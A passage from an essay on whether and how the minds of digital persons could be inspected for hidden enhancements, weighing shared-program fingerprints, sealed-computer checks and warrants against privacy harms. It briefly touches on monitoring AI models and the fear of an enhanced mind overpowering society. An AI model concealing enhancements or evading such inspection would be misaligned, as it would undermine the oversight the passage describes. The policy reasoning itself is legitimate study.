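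These designs protect a company's secrets, but a digital person needs other protections. To check a record, the sealed computer would have to rerun part of her mind. If the inspector chose an hour in which she was grieving, someone might have to live through that hour again before the computer erased its memory. Checking a few milliseconds at a time would probably avoid this. The stored records are also a danger, because a thief with a complete snapshot could run it and interrogate the person in it.

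The plans for AI models also protect different things than a person would. Under total research transparency, no human may look directly at a model's parameters or internal activity, mainly to prevent theft of the model, but its reasoning text and prompts are made public if anyone asks for them. A digital person would presumably want all of these kept private, especially her reasoning.

There is still a serious case for inspection. A matching fingerprint is good evidence that a person's machinery is standard, whereas ability tests can't rule out a hidden enhancement. Innocent people with unusual talent would benefit most. If a society feared that one enhanced mind could overpower it and had no way to check for one, it would probably suspect everyone and reduce everyone's quota. Inspection could also uncover people who had been copied and were being mistreated in secret. Bostrom and Shulman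 think society will need to govern what runs on any machine able to house a digital mind, which implies at least some inspection.

The case against inspection is that a search of a digital person's mind has no natural limit. Police who search a human's house cannot read her thoughts, but a search of a digital person's memory could expose her friends' secrets, her vote and everything she has decided not to say. No court could undo a leak of that information. Knowing she could be searched, she might avoid some thoughts. A government that can search minds for illegal algorithms could search them for disloyalty just as easily.

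This objection is strongest against searches of memory and thought, which also reveal the least about efficiency. Parameters are mostly opaque, and thoughts reveal plans and methods more than computing power. The fingerprint of a shared program is more useful and exposes much less, since a hash shared by a million uploads doesn't identify any of them. A reasonable law might therefore allow routine checks of machinery but require a warrant for anything further. A score well above what the best published methods can reach would be plausible grounds for a warrant, which could cover only short stretches of learning, not the rest of the person's memory.

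An AI person who had written her own code would be harder to treat fairly. No earlier approval would cover the code, so she would have to hand it over for study before anyone could say whether it was legal. She might consider that code as much a part of her mind as her memories.
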